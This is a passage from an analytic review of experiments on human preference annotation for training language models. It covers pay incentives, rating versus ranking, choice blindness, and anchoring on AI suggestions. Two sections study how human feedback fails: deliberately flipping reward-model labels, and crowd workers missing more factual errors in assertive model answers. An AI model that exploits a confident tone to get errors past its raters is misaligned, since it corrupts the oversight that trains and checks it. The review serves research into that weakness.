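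The researchers varied three things independently, which made eight groups. Half the workers had to enter the right value whenever they marked a claim incorrect, while the rest only had to mark it. The claims about the first three tables were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, four with a wrong claim and three with a correct one.

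The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy. But on average it was worth very little:

$$0.10 \times £0.75 = £0.075, \qquad \frac{£0.075}{£1.95} \approx 3.8\%$$

A worker's incentive to work harder depends on how much this amount would grow if she did. Workers spent about nine minutes on the ten tables. Suppose another three minutes would raise a worker's chance of winning from 10% to 20%. She would gain 7.5 pence on average, or £1.50 an hour, which is far less than the task itself paid, so she would do better to move on to another task.

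Although the bonus had no detectable effect, the experiment was large enough to detect a two-point difference in accuracy between other groups, so a much larger effect of the bonus would probably have shown up. A small prize for the top tenth is therefore unlikely to improve this sort of work much, but a bonus worth half of workers' pay might.

Some errors were also too hard to catch through effort alone. Workers caught 82% of claims with a spelling mistake or mistyped digits, and about 77% of those that took a real number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. One correct claim involved a distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and 21% of workers judged it correctly. Higher pay might have led workers to find more typos, but most workers would have needed training to spot the other errors.

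Three early errors didn't make workers more suspicious of later claims, and three correct claims didn't make them more trusting. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may have already had firm beliefs about AI, or judged each table on its own. A simpler possibility is that some workers missed the early errors and so had no reason to change their minds. The result doesn't rule out that trust builds up over weeks of grading.

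Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Some workers had taken a survey about AI a week earlier. Among them, those with more favourable views of AI accepted more wrong claims and were less accurate. Workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those with more favourable views. These are correlations, so they don't show that making annotators more sceptical would improve their work.

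### Extra work and the direction of errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, having to enter the right value made workers less likely to mark a claim incorrect. They accepted more of the wrong claims but rejected fewer of the correct ones. A simple comparison shows slightly higher accuracy with the extra work, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028), but a regression that adjusts for workers' characteristics, attitudes and time spent shows no difference.

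A fall in corrections can leave accuracy unchanged or even raise it, because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake. Suppose the extra work makes people miss 3 percentage points more of the wrong claims but wrongly reject 9 points fewer of the correct ones. With four wrong and three correct claims, the change in accuracy is

$$\frac{3 \times 9 - 4 \times 3}{7} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

If six of the seven claims had been wrong, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points. So the effect on accuracy depends partly on how often the AI is wrong, and the AI in the experiment was wrong more often than a developer would want.

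It's unclear which of the two accuracy results is right. Because people were randomly assigned, the simple comparison is fair without adjustment. The regression adjusts for time spent, which the extra work may have changed, so it could hide part of the effect. But a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence when the study has four outcomes for each of three manipulations. The safest conclusion is that extra work changed which mistakes people made but had little or no effect on how many they made.

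Preference annotation has similar asymmetries. If a platform asks for a written explanation only when annotators choose "A much better", they will probably choose "A slightly better" more often. The platform can avoid this by asking for an explanation after every choice, or by having someone else write the explanation, as Beck and colleagues recommend for corrections.

### Having to justify a judgment

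An annotator who has to explain her rating in writing knows that someone may question it. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself accountability. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on it in 1999 and concluded that it reduces some biases, leaves others unchanged and makes a few worse, depending on whom people expect to answer to and when they learn that they will have to.

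People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reached their judgments, and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know the audience's view tend to move toward it. If they learn about the audience only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have already said. Accountability can also make judgments worse when people try to consider everything, because they may give weight to irrelevant details.

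Annotation platforms meet some of these conditions. Contractors usually know in advance that someone may review their work. But they can often guess which answer the reviewer would pick, and the research suggests that they will then aim for agreement. If reviewers tend to like long, confident answers, accountability would strengthen that preference in the data. An annotator would have more reason to think carefully if the reviewer did not reveal a preferred answer and asked how she had checked the claim about the second tablet.

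### Paying for quality without a right answer

Most comparisons have no true label, so a developer can't pay annotators for accuracy on each one. She also can't tell from the finished model who judged badly, because its training data come from many annotators.

Two studies from 2025 apply the principal–agent model from economics to annotators' pay. In the model, a company offers a contract, and the annotator then decides how carefully to work. Careful work takes more effort, and the company sees only her score on a sample of checked items. In the simplest contract, she receives base pay plus a bonus if that score reaches a pass mark.

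Suppose the company mixes in 20 gold questions and pays the bonus for 17 or more right answers. An annotator gets every gold question right when she is careful, but she guesses on one item in five, and half her guesses are right. She then has a 90% chance of getting each gold question right and wins the bonus 87% of the time. If the company raises the number of gold questions to 100 and the pass mark to 85, she wins it 96% of the time. With more questions, her score tends to stay closer to 90%, which is above the pass mark, so guessing is less likely to lose her the bonus. To get full care from her, the company has to raise the required percentage as it adds questions.

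Extra checks therefore improve such contracts more slowly than a company might expect. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculate how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it saw the annotator's effort directly. With $n$ checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under a pass-mark bonus, and in proportion to $1/n$ if pay rises steadily with the score. If these rates held exactly, going from 25 to 100 checks would cut the shortfall by about 58% under the bonus and 75% under steadily rising pay. This favours pay that rises with the score. But the annotators in the model know the contract and respond to it precisely, while few workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey found the standards for keeping their job completely clear.

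The other study, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), gives two criteria for a good gold question. The answer should be nearly certain, so that a wrong response signals carelessness rather than different taste. The question should also look like all the others, or annotators will be careful only when they spot a test. The researchers propose choosing the comparisons where a reward model's confidence is highest, with experts making the final selection if needed. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's preference matched the human label in over 90% of the tenth of comparisons with the highest confidence.

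They then tested these gold questions on 90 Prolific annotators and compared them with a common attention check that tells people which option to select. Annotators who got every gold question right were more accurate on the rest of the task than those who missed at least one. This gap was larger than the one for the attention checks, so the gold questions were better at identifying good annotators. This doesn't show that the gold questions made anyone more careful, because the annotators' own answers determined which group they were in.

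Gold questions chosen this way are also poorly suited to catching a modest shared bias, because the method picks clear comparisons and such a bias mostly affects close ones. A reward model that already favours confident answers may also be most certain when the better answer sounds more confident, so an annotator could earn the bonus by following tone. A company could instead include comparisons like the tablets example, where experts agree that the more confident answer is wrong, so that annotators who rely on tone would lose money.

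### Living with the chosen answer

None of the experiments in this section required participants to use an answer they had chosen. The students in Nairobi could earn a month's income by answering correctly, but the experimenters could offer this only because they already knew the answers.

People's choices can change considerably when real money is at stake. In one experiment that Camerer and Hogarth cite, 31% of participants said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% bought one when they had to pay. People who divide a sum between themselves and a stranger also usually keep substantially more when the money is real. Camerer and Hogarth interpret these differences as people presenting themselves in a socially desirable way when it costs them nothing, which has little to do with effort or clear thinking.

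Annotators may do something similar. When comparing answers to a question about a missed tablet, an annotator might prefer the one with several warnings and a suggestion to see a doctor because it seems responsible, even though she would want the shorter answer if she had missed the tablet herself. Paying her for accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference, since neither answer is wrong, but having to use the answer she picked might. ChatGPT users who rate answers to their own questions come closest to being in that position, although they don't have to follow the answer they pick.

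Facing a real consequence wouldn't give raters knowledge they lack, either. A generalist who believes Answer B would take two tablets, might feel fine, and would then keep believing it. Consequences are more likely to improve judgment when people can test an answer before choosing and the result is quick and obvious. Someone who has to finish a timed task with the spreadsheet formula she picked has a good reason to try both formulas first. The researcher doesn't need to know in advance which one she will prefer.

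## Experiments on choosing, ranking and rating

A developer who wants to know which of two answers is better can ask an annotator to pick one, rank them with ties allowed, or score each from 1 to 7. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that the winner can depend on the method used, which would not happen if people were only reporting preferences they already had. An effect found with one method may therefore not appear with another.

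### Why the winner can change

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between paired bets and to put a price on each bet. In each pair, one bet offered a good chance of a small win, and the other a small chance of a larger one. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second, which psychologists call a preference reversal. One explanation is that people who have to answer in dollars focus more on the dollars they could win.

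Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite preference reversals as a reason to doubt that annotators report settled preferences. The doubt is reasonable, but one explanation for reversals doesn't transfer easily to ratings of AI outputs. It holds that people who price a bet in dollars give more weight to its dollar payoff, and no part of a chatbot's answer is measured in the same units as a score from 1 to 7.

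Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described another cause in 1988. They compared choosing with matching, in which a person fills in a missing number to make two options equally good. In one problem, two road-safety programmes differed in cost and lives saved. Most people chose the programme that saved more lives. When other people filled in a missing cost, most of their figures implied a preference for the cheaper programme. Tversky and his coauthors concluded that the most important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching. A person can justify a choice by pointing to the attribute that matters most, but to match two options she has to work out how much of one attribute would make up for a difference in the other.

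An invented example shows how such a shift could change an annotator's verdict. One answer to the tablets question is precise but stiff, and she would give it 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for readability. Another is friendlier but vaguer, with 6 for accuracy and 8 for readability. If she weighs both qualities equally when she scores, the friendly answer wins by 7 to 6. If accuracy gets 70% of the weight when she has to pick one, the precise answer wins:

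$$0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 4 = 6.8, \qquad 0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 8 = 6.6$$

The winner changes once accuracy has more than two-thirds of the weight. But scoring an answer differs from matching, so the 1988 experiments don't show that annotators' weights shift this way.

Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that the result can also depend on whether people see the options together. He asked people how much they would pay for one or both of two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one ($24 against $20). People who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19). Hsee argued that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, whereas anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

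Tone is probably like the cover, since an annotator can tell that an answer sounds friendly without seeing another. Missing information is more like the number of entries, because an answer that doesn't mention calling a pharmacist may seem complete until the annotator reads one that does. If Hsee's explanation applies to annotators, tone should matter more when they score answers one at a time, and omissions should matter more when they compare answers side by side.

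### Scores and rankings of the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran an early test on model answers. Mechanical Turk workers judged 500 pairs of short answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Thirteen workers scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw both answers and either picked one or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgments in each format, then checked whether the answer with the higher score also won the ranking.

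| Result | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same verdict in both forms, including ties | 40.6% |
| A winner in one form and a tie in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The forms therefore disagreed on 59.4% of comparisons. Bansal and colleagues give 58% for people in their introduction, but their tables give that figure for GPT-3.5, which they tested in the same way. Either number makes the conflict sound worse than it was, because only about a quarter of the disagreements were reversals and the rest involved a tie in one form.

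Rounding may have produced some of those ties. When Bansal and colleagues checked how well workers agreed, they rounded the average of three scores to a whole number. If they also did this when comparing the forms, averages of 5.33 and 4.67 would both have become 5 and counted as a tie.

Ordinary disagreement between people accounts for much of the rest. The researchers compared a fourth worker's ranking of each pair with the majority verdict of the other three. They gave full credit for the same verdict and half credit if only one side called a tie. On this measure, people who used the same form agreed 62.7% of the time. Scoring the table above in the same way gives

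$$40.6 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 45.0 = 63.1\%$$

so changing the form produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. This comparison probably understates the effect of the form. The 63.1% compares two groups of three, while the 62.7% compares a group of three with one person, whose judgment is noisier. Two groups of three who both ranked the answers would probably have agreed more often than 62.7%, and the effect of the form is the gap between that unknown figure and 63.1%.

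Both figures are also close to what chance would produce. Unrelated scores and rankings with the same shares of wins and ties would still have agreed about 56% of the time with half credit. The method is too noisy to show much about how response form affects annotators' judgments.

Bansal and colleagues also ran a test that resembles Hsee's. They asked workers to score two answers side by side from 1 to 7, and compared these scores with those for answers seen alone. The side-by-side and separate scores led to different verdicts on 58% of 500 comparisons, even though the scale was the same. Seeing the answers together may have changed what workers noticed, as Hsee would predict. But noise could again explain much of the difference, since one worker's score was typically about a point away from the average of three others, and a single point can create or break a tie.

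The workers' explanations don't settle the matter. According to the paper's abstract, people in one comparison gave denser answers higher scores but cared more about accuracy when ranking. In the example in the body of the paper, however, those who ranked the answers liked the denser one, and those who scored them marked it down for its density.

The choice between scoring and ranking had a clearer effect when the researchers evaluated trained models. They trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its rankings, and used each to select the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model. When people ranked the answers, the ranking-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points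 respectively. A developer who evaluated the models with rankings would therefore prefer to train on rankings, while one who evaluated them with scores would see almost no difference.

### Asking the same person twice

A researcher can separate the effect of the response format from noise by having the same person repeat the task. An annotator might rank 100 pairs of answers, rank them again a week later, and also score the answers. If her two rankings agree on 80 pairs, but her scores agree with her first ranking on only 65, about 20 of the 35 disagreements would probably have occurred even if the format had stayed the same. She should repeat the scoring as well, because scoring may be noisier than ranking.

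*Peering Through Preferences* has no such repeats, but a later paper, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), does. In that study, people compared chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the user. Ten people judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had said "slightly better", but with so few comparisons that difference could be due to chance.

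People who judge answers to their own questions repeat their preference only about 68% of the time, even when the form of the judgement stays the same. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the answer that won the ranking also got the higher score only 40% of the time. The change of form may explain some of this gap, but the two studies also had different participants and answers, and only one of them compared judgements made by the same person.

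Noise varies so much between studies that a measurement of it in one can't replace repeating the judgments in another. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and members of the public compared 209 pairs of answers, saying which was better or calling them equal. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. If Bansal and colleagues' workers had been that consistent, their 14.2% rate of opposite verdicts would have been strong evidence that the form had an effect.

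Scores for single items can also be unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical items that the same annotator had scored on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of such pairs in PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and in 35.7% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are. One PRISM annotator gave the same exchange, a greeting and an offer of help, scores of 10, 50 and 100. These weren't clean repeats, however. People in PRISM scored several models' opening replies side by side, so the greeting may have appeared next to better replies on some occasions than on others. The matched prompts in PluriHarms were similar in meaning but never identical.

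The more inconsistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so their inconsistency might not cancel out like random noise. But an annotator who gives every prompt 100 is both very strict and perfectly consistent, so part of this link could come from how the researchers measured inconsistency.

People may be more consistent when they describe answers than when they say which they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were and later rated the same pairs with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

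### Experts who used both forms

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists both rate and compare items, though the items were Chinese paintings rather than chatbot answers. Each specialist judged 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed.

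The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of quality and type of painting. One reason is that the experts used the scale very differently, and they didn't have to interpret it to say which of two paintings was better. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one expert gave the highest or lowest score 81% of the time, while another did so 10% of the time.

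Part of the advantage of comparing came from extra work. Each expert scored a painting once for each quality but compared it about 24 times, and comparing took 108 hours while scoring took 7. The experts also knew the paintings better when they compared them, because they had always scored them first. A fairer test compares the experts' direct choices with the choices inferred from their scores for the same pairs. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they chose directly, and their inferred choices agreed on 29%.

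This study's design is close to one that could measure the effect of form. It included repeated pairs, on which each expert gave the same verdict 78% to 93% of the time. But Zhao and colleagues mainly compared experts with one another, rather than checking how often each expert's scores contradicted her own choices.

The results give developers a reason to prefer comparisons when they want annotators to agree, but more agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate judgments. If every annotator prefers a confident tone, and differences in tone are easier to notice when answers appear side by side, comparisons would increase both agreement and the bias toward confident answers.

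### Changing the question or the screen

The wording of the question can matter too, even when people only pick one of two options. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. A vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules, then chose between two short stretches of driving. They could judge a stretch by the points it earned or by how good its decisions were. A vehicle that picks up coins while moving away from the goal can do well on the first standard and badly on the second.

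Training people to use either of these standards moved their choices toward it. When people trained on one game and then judged another, only the training in the points standard carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the other standard was too tiring to apply in an unfamiliar game.

Rewording the question had weaker effects. Only one of four tests of rewording found a statistically significant effect in the intended direction. In that test, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices toward the points standard. These experiments had nine or ten people per group, and the statistical tests appear to treat each person's many choices as independent, so even the significant results are less certain than they look.

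The researchers fixed how many points everything was worth, so people's choices probably changed because they applied those values differently, not because they adopted new ones. Something similar could happen in preference annotation. An annotator may consider warmth when asked "Which answer would you rather receive?" but focus on the second tablet when asked "Which answer gives the patient safer advice?" The driving game can't show how many annotators would switch, but it suggests that training might influence them more than a new question would.

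In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) provide stronger evidence from a real labelling task. They randomly assigned 917 US crowd workers to one of five screen designs and had each worker label up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All five groups labelled the same 3,000 tweets using the same definitions.

| Screen design | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
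|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Workers who saw both labels on one screen used each label less often than workers who saw any other design. Kern and colleagues suspect that this design is the most common, because it takes the fewest clicks. Some of the other differences between designs reflect the order of the tasks within a session.

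The researchers then trained BERT, a language model often used for classification, on the labels from each design. For offensive language, the one-screen design also affected the trained model's predictions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the four models trained on the other designs agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, while the model trained on the one-screen labels agreed with them at 0.68 to 0.75. It was also slightly less accurate when tested on labels from all five designs (77% against 79% to 80%). The differences for hate speech were less consistent.

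The workers labeled tweets rather than choosing between two answers, but they were paid annotators following written definitions, so they resembled the contractors who rate AI outputs more than Hsee's participants did. A developer who asks for helpfulness and safety scores on one screen might therefore get different scores, and a different reward model, by asking for them on separate screens.

### From following, revising and buying to rating

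Whether a laboratory result predicts a rating depends partly on what participants had to do. The most useful results come from participants who judged messages or chose between them. For example, Price and Stone's evidence for the confidence heuristic came from people comparing two advisors, so it is a better guide to choices between answers than to scores for single answers. Hsee's explanation, however, suggests that tone could matter even more in single scores. Research on repetition is a good guide to truthfulness scores because participants rated truthfulness. To predict an overall preference from it, a developer also has to know how much weight annotators give to truth.

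Results about revising an estimate apply less directly to annotation. They suggest that annotators will favour an answer that seems expert, but don't show how much this would change their choices or scores. Researchers would still need to test whether egocentric discounting makes an annotator who has formed her own answer favour the response closer to it, both when she chooses and when she scores.

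Following advice has consequences that rating it doesn't. A patient may give a higher rating to an answer that says to call a pharmacist before taking a second tablet, and still take the tablet because that is easier than calling. If an experiment changes how many people follow advice, it could have changed their opinion of the advice or only how easy it was to act on. Only a change of opinion should affect ratings, so the researcher has to measure both opinion and ease.

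Results about buying are the least useful, because annotators don't pay for answers, and real purchases also depend on how much money people have and whether they need the product. Hsee's dictionary study is an exception, because participants named a price without buying anything, which is close to giving a score. Its result is a good reason to test whether annotators notice a missing warning more often when they see both answers, but the tests on model answers so far are too noisy to tell.

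## Psychological effects tested on people who judge AI output

Some researchers have tested psychological effects directly on people who judge AI output. Their participants are often crowd workers of the kind developers hire, and the material often comes from language models, so applying the results to annotators requires fewer assumptions. But even with a familiar task and realistic material, a result may not predict annotators' choices, and the most striking of these experiments predicts little about them.

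### Swapping the chosen answer

People sometimes give reasons for a choice they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times per participant, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

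Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they mentioned afterwards are included. They explained choices they hadn't made in as much detail and with as much confidence as their real choices, and some praised features that only the face they had rejected had. Johansson and colleagues named this choice blindness, and wrote that the experiment supported no conclusions about its cause.

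In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the trick with chatbot answers. Fifty workers on Prolific each compared 20 pairs from a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train its models. Ten of the comparisons were each followed by a page that showed one answer, described it as the worker's choice, and asked why it was better. Four of these pages showed the answer the worker had rejected.

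Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. The 95% interval (86% to 94%) includes the 87% from the face study. One worker had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the answer the worker had rejected, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu treats missing the swap as evidence against the assumption that annotators report stable preferences. But an annotator who weighs both answers carefully and then forgets their wording would miss the swap, just like one who picks at random, so missing it doesn't show that the first choice was arbitrary. Repeating the comparison a week later would be a better test, since only the careful annotator would usually make the same choice again.

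The workers' written reasons suggest that many choices weren't arbitrary. Of the 182 reasons that didn't mention the swap, 69 described something in the answer the worker had originally chosen, 42 described something in the substituted answer, and 71 were too vague to match to either. More workers seem to have remembered their original choice than to have invented reasons for the substituted one, though the counts are approximate because language models did most of the sorting.

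Some workers also noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, which together with the 11 who did object makes 20 of the 50. The page asked for a reason without asking whether the answer was the right one, and workers who want to finish have little to gain by reporting what looks like a website fault. The 91% therefore measures how often workers failed to object, and they probably failed to notice less often than that.

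Weak memory may explain many of the remaining cases. Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, describes an earlier experiment in which witnesses picked someone from a line-up and the experimenters later swapped that person for someone else. Witnesses who had picked correctly were more likely to report the swap afterwards. A witness needs a good memory both to choose correctly and to notice the swap. An annotator has both answers in front of her when she chooses, so she can choose well and still miss a later swap because she remembers little of what she read.

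The close match between 91% and 87% may also be partly luck, because detection varies a lot between groups. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 10% of swaps at the time, but more than half when researchers asked afterwards. Children noticed about half or more at the time in most tests. Personal relevance made little difference for the adolescents, so having no stake in a comparison may not explain why annotators miss swaps.

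The result is hard to apply to preference annotation, mainly because real platforms don't swap answers. A platform records the annotator's choice when she clicks, and a later failure of memory can't change that record. Wu acknowledges that standard annotation doesn't ask for written reasons and that professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen. The experiment is more relevant to projects that ask for reasons. If people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, a developer shouldn't rely on annotators' explanations to learn why they preferred an answer.

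Choice blindness can also affect what people like. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people sometimes like a rejected option more after an experimenter presents it as their choice. This supports Wu's broader claim that the way researchers ask for preferences can change them. But people may still have had good reasons for a preference that an experimenter can change.

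### Flipping labels in the training data

Wu also tested how much wrong labels harm reward models, in another experiment that used no annotators. Wu reversed the winner in a random share of about 160,000 existing comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between winning and losing answers for a small model, and reversing 33% halved it for a larger one.

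Neither figure is comparable to the 91% from the human experiment, which is the rate of undetected swaps, not of wrong labels. Annotators would also have to guess on twice as many comparisons as they reverse, because half of their guesses will match the answer they would have chosen anyway. Reversing 10% of labels, for example, takes guessing on 20% of comparisons. Annotators would therefore have to guess on about a third of comparisons to halve the smaller model's gap, and on about two-thirds to halve the larger one's.

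A smaller gap doesn't necessarily change which answer scores higher. When 10% of labels were reversed, the small model picked the preferred answer in new comparisons only 0.9 percentage points less often. Wu sees this as a warning that a model can be damaged without losing much accuracy, but it could also mean that random errors did little damage at that level. Both readings are partly right, because accuracy barely fell but the model trained on the reversed labels disagreed with the original model on 11% of comparisons.

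Reversing the 30% of comparisons that the original reward model found closest did much more harm than reversing the 30% it found clearest. Wu links this to annotators being least certain about close comparisons. But annotators who guessed on close comparisons would reverse only about half of them. They would reverse them all only if they consistently favored the wrong answer, for example because they all liked a confident tone.

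### Confident answers and missed errors

The confidence heuristic predicts that annotators will trust an answer more when it sounds certain. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran an early test of this with real model output. They asked five language models to summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to request answers that were cautious and uncertain, authoritative and persuasive, simpler in language, or more complex. They also collected some answers without any style instruction.

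Crowd workers on Prolific then judged 1,500 answers, two at a time. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. Workers marking errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error, because the instructions given to the models might have changed how many errors they made. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

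| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowd workers | Marked by the researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 points |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 points |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 points |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the most assertive answers, even though the researchers found the most errors there. The workers marked errors about half as often as the researchers did in hesitant answers, but only about a tenth as often in assertive ones. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented information in the user's request.

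The direction of the results fits the confidence heuristic, but the sizes of the differences are uncertain. The researchers checked 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, which is only about 60 per kind, and fewer after removing refusals. A rough calculation suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain the 17-point difference between the gaps for hesitant and assertive answers, but could easily explain the 6-point difference between the gaps for ordinary and assertive answers. The smaller difference matters more to a developer whose model already sounds fairly confident.

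The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one model instructed to sound hesitant said it didn't know much about it and described ordinary gin instead. When instructed to sound assertive, it gave a recipe for sloe gin. A worker might have preferred the second answer because it answered the question. Errors in assertive answers may also have been harder to spot for reasons unrelated to tone.

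The same problem affects the link between assertiveness and overall quality. The two ratings had a strong correlation of 0.68. They came from different workers, so the correlation can't be due to individual workers giving similar scores to everything. But it doesn't show that sounding assertive raised the quality scores. Better answers may sound more assertive because they are specific and complete, and Hosking and colleagues say the direction of the relationship is hard to determine. Complexity had a weaker correlation with quality, at 0.53.

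In the part of the study with no instructions about tone, Hosking and colleagues tested whether workers could judge one quality without being influenced by another. They sometimes replaced an answer with one the same model had written for a different prompt. The swap made the answer irrelevant, but it didn't introduce false facts or contradictions. Workers still marked more factual errors and contradictions in these answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a poor first impression affected the detailed ratings. If so, a developer who asks for a separate truthfulness score may still get one affected by tone or relevance.

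Asking workers to check an answer for errors just before they scored its overall quality made their scores more closely related to the errors they had marked. This supports the prediction from persuasion research that instructions can direct attention to content. But such checks can't help much with errors that workers fail to find, and they missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

All the models in this study date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models make different errors and may express confidence differently, so the finding that people miss factual errors is more likely to hold for them than the exact gaps in the table. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same weakness in people who talked to much newer chatbots, although they didn't vary tone on its own.

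### Labels suggested by an AI

Annotators sometimes see an AI's suggested label before giving their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) expected this to cause anchoring. But an AI's suggestion may be right, unlike the irrelevant numbers in the Nairobi experiment, so following it can be sensible.

Schroeder and colleagues hired 410 Prolific workers to label excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts about health and vaccines in New York during the pandemic, and workers could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as a list of suggested tags, as a list described as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen. Each worker labelled about 20 excerpts under one condition, and five workers labelled each excerpt.

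Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, a majority applied between 81% and 87%, depending on how the labels appeared. Telling workers that the labels came from AI didn't remove the effect. All five workers agreed with GPT-4 most often when the labels were highlighted in advance, applying 38% of its labels, compared with 8% without suggestions.

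GPT-4's suggested tags changed what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. Workers without the suggestions found four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data. Workers who saw the list of tags found 19, which made reliance on data one of the more common personal motivations instead of the rarest.

Showing people GPT-4's suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Schroeder and colleagues measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds labels that people don't use or misses labels that they do. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against those of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. The score for Llama 3.1, another language model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw its suggestions.

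Part of this increase could be a real improvement in the labels. With 20 labels to remember, workers may overlook some that they would agree with once they saw them. Workers who saw suggestions took at least as long per excerpt as those who didn't, though they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They were no more likely to fail test questions and reported more confidence in their work. But there were no expert labels to check whether the suggestions made the final labels more accurate. Researchers could test this by including some clearly wrong suggestions, much as *Bias in the Loop* used false claims with known answers.

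The experiment is closer to advice research than to the usual anchoring experiments. Workers received a recommendation without first recording their own view, and a majority adopted most of what it recommended. This fits the weaker evidence on choices between options, but contrasts with how people discount advice after making a numerical estimate. A further condition could test whether committing to an answer makes people resist the AI's suggestions, by having workers label each excerpt before seeing them.

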